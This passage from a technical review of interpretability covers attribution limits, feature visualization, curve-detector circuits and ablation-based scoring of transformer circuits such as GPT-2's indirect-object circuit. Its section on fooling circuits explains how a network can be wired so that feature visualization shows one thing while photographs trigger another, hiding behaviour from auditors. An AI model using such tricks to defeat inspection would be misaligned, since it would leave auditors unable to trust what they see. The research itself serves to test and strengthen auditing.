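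An outsider may not have free access to the model either. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider auditors who suspect that a company's explanations are misleading. The auditors can collect the company's decisions and explanations and look for inconsistencies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries this check requires, which suggest that such auditing is generally hard.

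### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Integrated gradients gives feature j the score w_j(x_j − x̄_j), and dividing by the feature's difference from the baseline recovers the weight exactly. For curved models, assuming a limit on the slope restores some of the lost information. If every model under consideration had a slope between −1 and 1, a score of 1 in the one-variable example would rule out B and leave only models that rise steadily from 0 to 1. This assumption fits ordinary image classifiers poorly, as VGG-16's response to the altered panda photograph shows.

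The theorem applies to marginal SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the values of the known ones. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, so it can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. The construction is then no longer guaranteed to leave the other scores unchanged. This is not a reason to prefer conditional SHAP, because giving credit to an ignored feature is misleading in a different way.

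The theorem does not apply to methods that answer a stated local question. At x = 1 the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, and both are correct about sufficiently small changes. Similarly, covering part of a photograph with a grey patch shows how the network responds to that particular change. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight common methods, including the gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and a form of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model and differ only in the neighbourhood they fit it on and in how they measure the error. On this view, the scores for A and B are correct for the whole interval from 0 to 1, but it is a mistake to use them to answer a question about the area around 1.

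Choosing a smaller neighbourhood has a price, however. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with a set F of functions that the user considers possible. F_predict contains those that agree with the model's output at the input in question, and F_explain contains those that also share its explanation there. To measure how varied a set is, they use its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its functions can fit random labels σ_i of +1 or −1 at n random points:

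R_n(F) = E sup_{f ∈ F} (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i)

An explanation is *informative* if R_n(F_explain) is smaller than R_n(F_predict). Any reduction will do, so this is not a high bar.

The gradient meets this condition when F contains only linear functions with bounded coefficients, because a value and a gradient completely determine a linear function. It fails when F contains all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Any such function can be changed in a tiny region around the input to give it the required gradient there, without changing its value at any of the n points. The functions with that gradient can therefore fit random labels as well as all of F can. Requiring the functions to be nearly linear does not solve this, since a function can stay close to a line and still have a very different slope. For example, x + 0.01 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but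 its slope varies between −99 and 101.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one input at a time is bound to fail. That may be too strong for some purposes. Their criterion concerns behaviour across the whole input space, and the gradient gives the effect of a very small change even where the criterion counts it as uninformative. But few practical questions are about changes that small. The loan applicant wants to know the effect of saving a few hundred pounds more. Neither method can settle this, because the gradient depends only on how the function behaves immediately around the current input, while scores with a distant baseline also depend on how it behaves much further away.

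Two remedies follow from the same analysis. A developer can show that the model belongs to a simpler class, because gradients become informative when slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative on shallow decision trees. Or the developer can certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods, without such additions, would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Their results are for tabular data, and they leave the consequences for image classifiers to later work. Unrestricted freedom also causes problems for explanations of mechanism, as a comparable theorem for causal abstraction shows.

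### Rankings of correlated features

People often use only the order of the scores, for example to report that income mattered more than age. When features are correlated, this order can change every time someone retrains the model. If x₁ and x₂ are almost always equal, a network that computes x₁ makes nearly the same predictions as one that computes x₂, but x₁ scores highest in the first network and x₂ in the second.

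A May 2026 preprint turns this observation into an impossibility theorem. It calls a ranking of features faithful if it follows each model's own scores, stable if it is the same for every trained model, and total if it orders every pair of features. No ranking can be all three if some model scores x₁ higher and another scores x₂ higher. A total ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, which contradicts one model's scores. If the two features are interchangeable, a new training run is equally likely to produce either order. The preprint also reports unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

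A proof assistant, software that verifies each step of a proof, has checked the theorem, but it cannot check whether trained networks meet the assumption that opposite orders occur. The preprint argues that opposite orders do occur when the features play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. For neural networks, its further claims depend on training producing one dominant feature in each correlated group, and its formulas for the size of the effect are meant as order-of-magnitude estimates. Its definition of faithfulness treats the scores as the truth about the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues give good reason not to treat them that way.

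Instability across training runs is not evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because the two networks in the example compute different things. Evaluations can easily confuse a model's use of a feature with that feature's role in the data. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England staff blog, fitted four kinds of model to synthetic data 500 times and compared the feature rankings from four explanation methods with the coefficients that generated the data. When features are correlated, a method could do badly on this comparison either because it misdescribed the model or because it correctly described a model that relied on a substitute feature.

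The preprint's solution is to average the scores over many separately trained models and to accept ties between interchangeable features. This makes sense for someone who wants to know which features help with prediction. It is less useful to an auditor judging one deployed model, because the average may not describe any of the models averaged.

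## Feature visualization and the first circuits in ImageNet networks

Attribution scores explain a network's output for one input at a time. *Feature visualization* is meant to show what a part of the network responds to in general, by generating an image that activates it strongly. The part is usually a *unit*, which is a single neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI combined such images with the weights between units to explain how an ImageNet classifier detects curves, dog heads and cars. The generated images turned out to be weak evidence about how the network handles photographs, so these explanations depend heavily on the other tests that support them.

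### Generating an image for a unit

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on image x. Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the image

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where R(x) is a *regularizer*, a penalty for images with unwanted properties, and λ sets its strength. The search usually starts from random noise and changes all the pixels a little at each step, in the direction that raises the bracketed quantity fastest:

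x ← x + η ∇_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where η is the step size. For a linear unit, a(x) = w·x, with the penalty R(x) = ½|x|², the gradient is w − λx, so the search ends at x* = w/λ. The image is then a picture of the unit's own weights. Units in deeper layers are nonlinear and have no such formula.

Without a regulariser, the optimised image tends to look like fine-grained noise, though it activates the unit strongly. One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. With such constraints, images for units in early layers show lines, curves and textures, and those for later layers show recognisable fragments of objects, often in impossible arrangements.

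In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trace feature visualization to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and note that later regularizers made the images more intuitively appealing. Appeal was a poor guide to the faithfulness of saliency maps, and it influences these images too. There is no principled rule for when to stop the search for an image. Geirhos and colleagues normally ran it for 512 steps, but for one figure they stopped some searches much earlier because the images looked better.

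### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks that they called deliberately speculative. Their examples came from InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier.

Olah and colleagues claimed that *features* are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, f(x) = v·h(x), where h(x) lists the layer's activations and v gives each neuron a weight. Often only one neuron has a nonzero weight. Their second claim, about *circuits*, was that the weights between features form understandable algorithms. Their third, *universality*, was that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They argued that if universality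 were false, researchers could still study circuits but might have to concentrate on a few important models.

A car detector in one of InceptionV1's middle layers illustrates what Olah and colleagues call a circuit. Its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and to wheel detectors in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector. The researchers call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

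### Testing the curve detectors

The most thoroughly studied neurons were the curve detectors, ten neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) claims that curves cause these neurons to fire, that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover all orientations.

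Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with an added term that rewarded variety in the images. But a neuron may also respond weakly to other things, so Cammarata and colleagues examined ImageNet photographs too. One of them labelled more than 800 image crops without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The strongest activations of 3b:379, the neuron they studied most closely, came almost entirely from curves.

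However, the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, which is the level times its probability, so an activation of 500 in one case out of a thousand counts as much as an activation of 5 in one case out of ten. Curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the total.

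The remaining 45% is open to interpretation. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. In support, they show that many crops labelled as having no curve contain faint ones, which became visible when they visualized the earlier units that had activated the neuron. This is some evidence, but someone who expects curves is likely to find them in such visualizations, and the blind labelling was meant to prevent this bias.

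Simple drawings of curves, which allowed tighter control, raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles activated it too, mostly when one of their two lines matched the tangent of the preferred curve, and rounder angles activated it more. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its response faded and its neighbour's increased. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

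These experiments treat the neuron as a black box, so Olah and colleagues also read the weights that connect simpler curve detectors in the previous layer to the full curve detectors. Each pair of neurons has a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Where the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the large positive weights trace the shape of the curve, so the full detector adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the larger curve. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, and the pattern rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation. This reading leaves out one ReLU between the layers and many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

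In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built a replacement by hand, using a short program to set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers. The weights followed the algorithm they had inferred and involved no training. On drawn curves of various radii and orientations, the artificial neurons' activations approximated those of the natural ones. The algorithm is therefore sufficient to produce roughly the right responses to drawings, but this test does not measure how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial neurons in place.

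In the table, "outputs" are the activations of a curve detector, not the classifier's final answer.

| Test | Faithfulness claim it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Causal relevance of curves to the neuron | Photographs may activate it differently |
| Labelled photographs | Matching outputs | 45% of the average output lacks a labelled curve |
| Drawings and rotated photographs | Causal relevance of shape and orientation | Shapes that nobody tried |
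| Reading the weights | Matching mechanism | Many small weights |
| Hand-written neurons | Matching outputs | Another algorithm could give similar responses |

The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than any single row of the table suggests, because the hand-written neurons use the same algorithm that the researchers had read from the weights. The match could be accidental only if the researchers had misread the weights and the hand-written neurons still produced nearly the right responses. But all five tests concern what activates the curve detectors and how, and none measures how much the detectors affect the classifier's decisions.

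### Selective neurons and neurons with several meanings

A neuron can have a clear meaning without being important. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that a neuron's *class selectivity*, roughly how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the others, does not predict how much ablating it reduces the network's performance. Suppose, for example, that a network's cat score is 0.1h₁ + 2h₂. Neuron h₁ is 10 for cats and 0 for everything else, while h₂ is 5 for cats and 4 for everything else. Cats score 11 and everything else scores 8, a gap of 3. Removing the perfectly selective h₁ leaves a gap of 2, but removing h₂ leaves a gap of only 1. A neuron's importance depends on its outgoing weights and on what the other neurons contribute, and a picture of what activates the neuron doesn't show either of these.

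The opposite problem is a *polysemantic* neuron, which has several meanings. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualizations of it contain distinct eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it does not respond to some subtle property they share. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately. Olah and colleagues regarded this as a major challenge to their programme, and hoped to "unfold" networks into features with one meaning each.

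Researchers later pursued that hope with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to InceptionV1. They separated some polysemantic neurons into features with more specific meanings and revealed new curve detectors at orientations between those of the known ones. The 2020 study had already reported gaps in its family of ten and suggested that neurons responding to curves in two orientations helped to fill them. The 2024 results are early and rest on selected examples.

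*Structuring Sparsity*, a June 2026 preprint, questions whether separate curve detectors are the right description. Orientation is continuous and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so the pair (cos θ, sin θ) can represent every orientation θ as a point on a circle. The preprint found that one small block of directions covers all curve orientations as a connected whole, while individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features each respond to a narrow range of orientations. It also explains why some families of curve neurons in earlier work respond equally to orientations 180° apart. These neurons respond to a second pattern, (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), which repeats every half turn.

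This weakens the assumption that a neuron, or even a single direction, is the natural unit for describing the mechanism. It does not refute the experiments on individual neurons, which do respond to curves as described.

### Networks that fool feature visualization

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's visualization can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They built a new unit A that responds to photographs as F does but has the same visualization as D. For this they trained a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization, including the unfinished images along the way. Two intermediate units, B and C, then select which signal reaches A:

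B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. With k = 10, D = 3 and F = 5, for example:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5, same as F |
| Synthetic image | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3, same as D |

Geirhos and colleagues attached such a *fooling circuit* to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, so that each class had the visualization of another class. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.15% to 68.74% because E misclassified 0.5% of the images. In another version, they replaced D with a filter shaped like the *Mona Lisa*, and the painting appeared in the visualization.

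They also fooled the method without a classifier, by exploiting the fact that synthetic images usually activate units far more than photographs do. They added an extra unit to each of 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 and set its threshold just too high for any photograph to reach. The extra units then determined the visualizations, which became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

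A company could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, but few networks are deliberately manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for a similar split in an ordinary InceptionV1. If the visualization of a class shows what the network recognises in photographs of that class, both should activate similar units throughout the network. They took ten classes with ten visualizations each and computed, layer by layer, the rank correlation between the activations from a photograph and from a visualization. They scaled the result so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two of different classes 0.

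The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualization of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than to a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. Like the randomization test for saliency maps, this check can provide evidence against a method but cannot prove that the method is faithful.

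Their conclusion may be too broad. The comparison covers only visualizations of whole classes, because those are the only units for which researchers know in advance what the response should be. The result does not transfer directly to a unit such as a curve detector, which has just a few layers before it. The correlation also includes every position in a layer, so a visualization that repeats a cat's eyes all over the frame could score low even if it activated the same eye detectors as a photograph, but in different places. Still, a visualization that explained how the network recognises cats should produce activations somewhat like those of cat photographs in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues found detectors for parts of objects.

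### What the strongest activation reveals

Better regularizers might produce images that pass this check, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search would reveal little about an unknown unit. In their theorem, a user receives the image that activates the unit most, the image that activates it least, and both activations, f_max and f_min. The user then predicts the activation f(x) for a new image x. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than

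(f_max − f_min) / 2

No other rule for reading the images has a better worst-case guarantee if the unit could be any neural network. This remains true even if the user knows that the unit's function is piecewise linear, or that it never decreases.

The proof uses pairs of functions with the same extremes. For x between 0 and 1, both max(0, 2x − 1) and min(1, 2x) have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = ½, the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction from these extremes alone is off by at least ½ for one of them.

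Even linearity is not always enough when there are several inputs. Let two pixels range from 0 to 1, and compare

f = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

g = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

Both functions have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The extremes are enough to infer the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

However, the theorem's strength depends on the function. The two extremes determine a linear function of a single input, and for convex functions Geirhos and colleagues prove only half the error bound. A penalty on the size of the image can also make feature visualization informative for linear units, because the search then ends at w/λ, which preserves the relative sizes of the weights. Like the theorem on attribution scores, this one covers only the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks contain units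 that would mislead a user.

Experiments with people suggest that feature visualizations are often informative. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that activate a unit strongly or weakly and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants who saw feature visualizations did better than chance, though the task was made easier by using one photograph that activated the unit extremely strongly and one that activated it extremely weakly. Participants did better still when they saw ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) also found that photographs helped more, and found no evidence that feature visualizations gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simpler alternatives.

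Geirhos and colleagues used later data of this kind to test their theory's prediction that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search. Units whose gradient turned less tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. But the correlation was only 0.02 when they measured how far the whole path strayed from a straight line. They treat the result as preliminary.

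### Visualizations as hypotheses

Defenders of the circuits programme can accept most of this criticism, because they use feature visualization to suggest what a unit might do and then test the suggestion. Olah wrote in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a satisfactory understanding. In *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. InceptionV1, for instance, has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and heads that face right. When researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. Unlike the tests on curve detectors, this one shows that a unit affects the network's classifications.

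This reply works well against the fooling circuit. Photographs that activate unit A would show feathers, while its visualization shows a donut, and its incoming weights would lead to two separate sources. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and advise combining it with other methods. They add that an adversary can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

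But the defenders sometimes treat visualizations as evidence, not just as hypotheses. *Zoom In* says that visualization "establishes a causal link", and that together with strongly activating photographs it already makes quite a strong argument. *Curve Detectors* describes an investigation of ten neurons that took months, but says that for neurons nobody has time to study so closely, a glance at such images usually reveals the main function. Visualization establishes a causal link only in the limited sense that a certain pattern can activate the unit. The fooling circuit shows that photographs may activate it for a different reason. The evidence for the curve detectors is strong because the researchers did much more than look at images, so it doesn't provide the same support for neurons they identified from pictures alone.

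Automated pruning could cover more of a network than analysis by hand. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* extracts a circuit for each category by removing connections, then scores how well the circuit preserves the function of the original output unit. The median circuit needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. Circuits typically peaked at 188% of that score, with about 13% of the connections. The study's explanation is that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways. If so, the best-scoring circuits have lost part of the original computation, and their high scores measure task performance rather than faithfulness to the network.

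## How transformer circuits are found and scored by ablation

Researchers use ablation to find circuits in transformers and to score them. The usual score is a circuit's sufficiency, the share of the model's performance that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. In this section, faithfulness therefore means that the circuit's outputs match the model's, although researchers often make claims about mechanism too. Work published between 2022 and 2024 showed that the score depends heavily on the details of the ablation.

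### The circuit for indirect objects

In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI) because the correct next word, Mary, is the indirect object. They generated the prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

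They measured performance by the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

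Wang and colleagues claim that the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attribute this algorithm to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second John, attend to the first and signal the repetition |
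| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to John, the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Replace the name movers if researchers disable them |

The circuit contains no MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left all of the model's MLP layers running in every test, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out.

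### Activation patching and path patching

To locate the heads that matter, researchers can use activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt. For IOI, the second John might become Mary, which makes John the right answer.
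3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with its saved value from the clean run.

With LD for the logit difference between the original right answer and the other name, the head's score is

patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) ÷ (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −2.1. The head restores 1.4 of the 7 points lost, so its score is 1.4/7 = 0.2. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones carry information about the right name.

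This procedure does not separate heads that act on the output directly from heads that act through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed *path patching*, which measures the effect of a sender, such as one head, on a receiver, such as another head's queries, keys or values. A head computes a query at the current position and compares it with keys from earlier positions. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value the head copies.

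Path patching needs an IOI prompt and an *ABC prompt*, which has the same template but three unrelated names and so no right answer:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the IOI prompt with the sender set to its ABC value and every other head frozen at its saved IOI value. The MLP layers respond normally.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in that run.
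4. Run the IOI prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Because the other heads are frozen in the second step, the sender can influence the receiver only directly or through MLP layers.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head) lowered the logit difference most, so they called these the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they called those the negative name movers. They traced the name movers' queries back to the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads' values back to the duplicate token and induction heads. They then traced the induction heads' keys back to the previous token heads.

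These effects show that one head matters to another but not what it does, so the claimed roles needed separate tests. To check that name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues simulated a head that attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from prompts that reversed the position of the first John, the identity of the repeated name, or both. The results roughly fitted

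logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is intact, unrelated or reversed. The S-inhibition heads therefore mainly convey where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was. This is evidence about mechanism, and an ablation score could not have provided it. The evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads is thinner, and Wang and colleagues list further checks that they had no time to run.

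### Scoring the circuit

To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues used *mean ablation*. They replaced each head's output with its average over ABC prompts from the same template wherever the circuit does not use that output. The average removes information that varies among those prompts, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as that a name should come next. Averaging over IOI prompts would have kept too much information, because every IOI prompt contains a repeated name.

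If F(C) is the average logit difference of circuit C and F(M) that of the full model, then

logit difference recovered = F(C) ÷ F(M) × 100%

The circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%.

A circuit can score well and still omit much of what the model uses. When Wang and colleagues left out the backup and negative name movers and a few weaker heads, the remaining 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. They therefore added two criteria. *Circuit completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both, so that for every subset K of the circuit

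|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. *Minimality* requires every head v in the circuit to matter in some context, so that for at least one subset K

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

should be large.

The capped sum min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 shows what these criteria add. A circuit that contains only *a* has the same output as the full function, 1. Removing *a* from both lowers the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the full function's at 1, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit {a, b} passes this test. It is also minimal, because removing *b* changes the output by 1 once *a* is gone, and vice versa.

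The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. The circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the worst subsets found some where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

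Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model discards repeated names, repeating Mary would make it choose John more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer John in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%, whereas adding a sentence that repeated John had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

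### Automating the search with ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long time. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It compares next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) ÷ Q(t))

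which is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Let G be the full graph of the model and H the part that has survived so far. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with H = G and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Call the result H_new.
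3. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until every edge has been tested.

The threshold τ limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, a thousand removals could together add almost 10, so the final circuit still has to be scored as a whole.

On a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, it could recover a circuit containing only heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, but it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. In another task, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

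Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because matching the logit difference made the search unstable. A partial circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model, so removing a useful edge can look like an improvement. In one IOI run with an early version of the search that maximised the logit difference, the difference ranged between 1.5 and 5.0.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also reports a control similar to the randomization test for saliency maps. It applies ACDC and two other search methods to networks whose trained weights were reset. All three methods matched the trained network much better than the reset one, which suggests that they pick up something the network has learned. The other two methods could still partly fit the reset network, most clearly with zero ablation, so they may be more likely than ACDC to find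 circuits that do not exist. ACDC is also slow because it tests edges one at a time, and later methods approximate the effects with gradients.

### Six choices behind one score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept published circuits fixed and varied the tests. They identified six choices that define an ablation.

- **Granularity:** whether the parts are layers, heads, neurons or something finer.
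- **Component type:** whether the ablation changes nodes, edges or whole paths. Changing a node affects everything that reads its output, but changing an edge affects only one reader.
- **Value:** zero, a mean, noise, or the activation from another prompt, which they call *resample ablation*.
- **Token positions:** all positions, or only those where the circuit does not use the component.
- **Direction:** whether the ablation removes clean information from a clean run or restores it in a corrupted run.
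- **Set:** whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else.

Together, the last two choices determine whether the test measures the circuit's necessity (ablating it in a clean run) or its sufficiency (ablating everything else). Researchers can also test sufficiency by restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. This test is more lenient than it appears, because clean information can leave the circuit through edges outside it.

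Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, on gender bias, factual recall, IOI, automated discovery (ACDC), completing Python docstrings, the greater-than task and recalling an athlete's sport. No two studies made the same six choices. The last column of the table combines direction and set.

| Study | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Restore circuit |
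| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Node | Resample | Specific | Restore circuit |
| IOI (2022) | Heads | Node; path for discovery | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
| ACDC (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample | All | Ablate the rest |
| Docstring (2023) | Heads | Node | Resample | All; specific for discovery | Restore circuit |
| Greater-than (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | All | Ablate the rest |
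| Sports (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | Specific | Ablate the rest |

These differences change the scores considerably. Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular positions but scored it by ablating nodes, which gave 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at those positions instead, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because the edge-level test best represents the original hypothesis. A score of 130% is as far from matching the model as 70%. The edge-level test removes more of the model, since the node-level test keeps every connection between the retained heads. The higher edge-level score therefore suggests that some of the connections missing from the circuit normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

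Ablating at all positions lowered the score, as did using resample instead of mean ablation. The score rose with the number of ABC prompts in the average. It was also higher for prompts that repeat the first name mentioned than for those that repeat the second. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found automatically with 5% of GPT-2's edges also scored higher on the first kind of prompt, whichever kind the search had used. However, none of these scores exceeded 0.20, where 1 means full recovery.

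The arithmetic matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed the percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1:

- Percentage of the averages: 2 ÷ 2.25 = 89%
- Average of the percentages: (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%

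Averaging first is safer, because the percentage for a single prompt can become huge when the model scores the two names almost equally. If the scores differ by 0.01 in the model and by 2 in the circuit, the circuit "recovers" 20,000% of the model's difference.

Averaging first also hides how much the scores vary. On individual IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit resembles the model on average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

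The docstring and sports circuits were similarly sensitive. In the sports task, mean-ablating the entire model reduces accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Resample-ablating the entire model reduces it to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, and the model gives that athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The original study was trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute it.

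### Two correct circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues argue against dividing these tests into right and wrong ones. They use *Tracr*, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that researchers know the algorithm in advance. Their example computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

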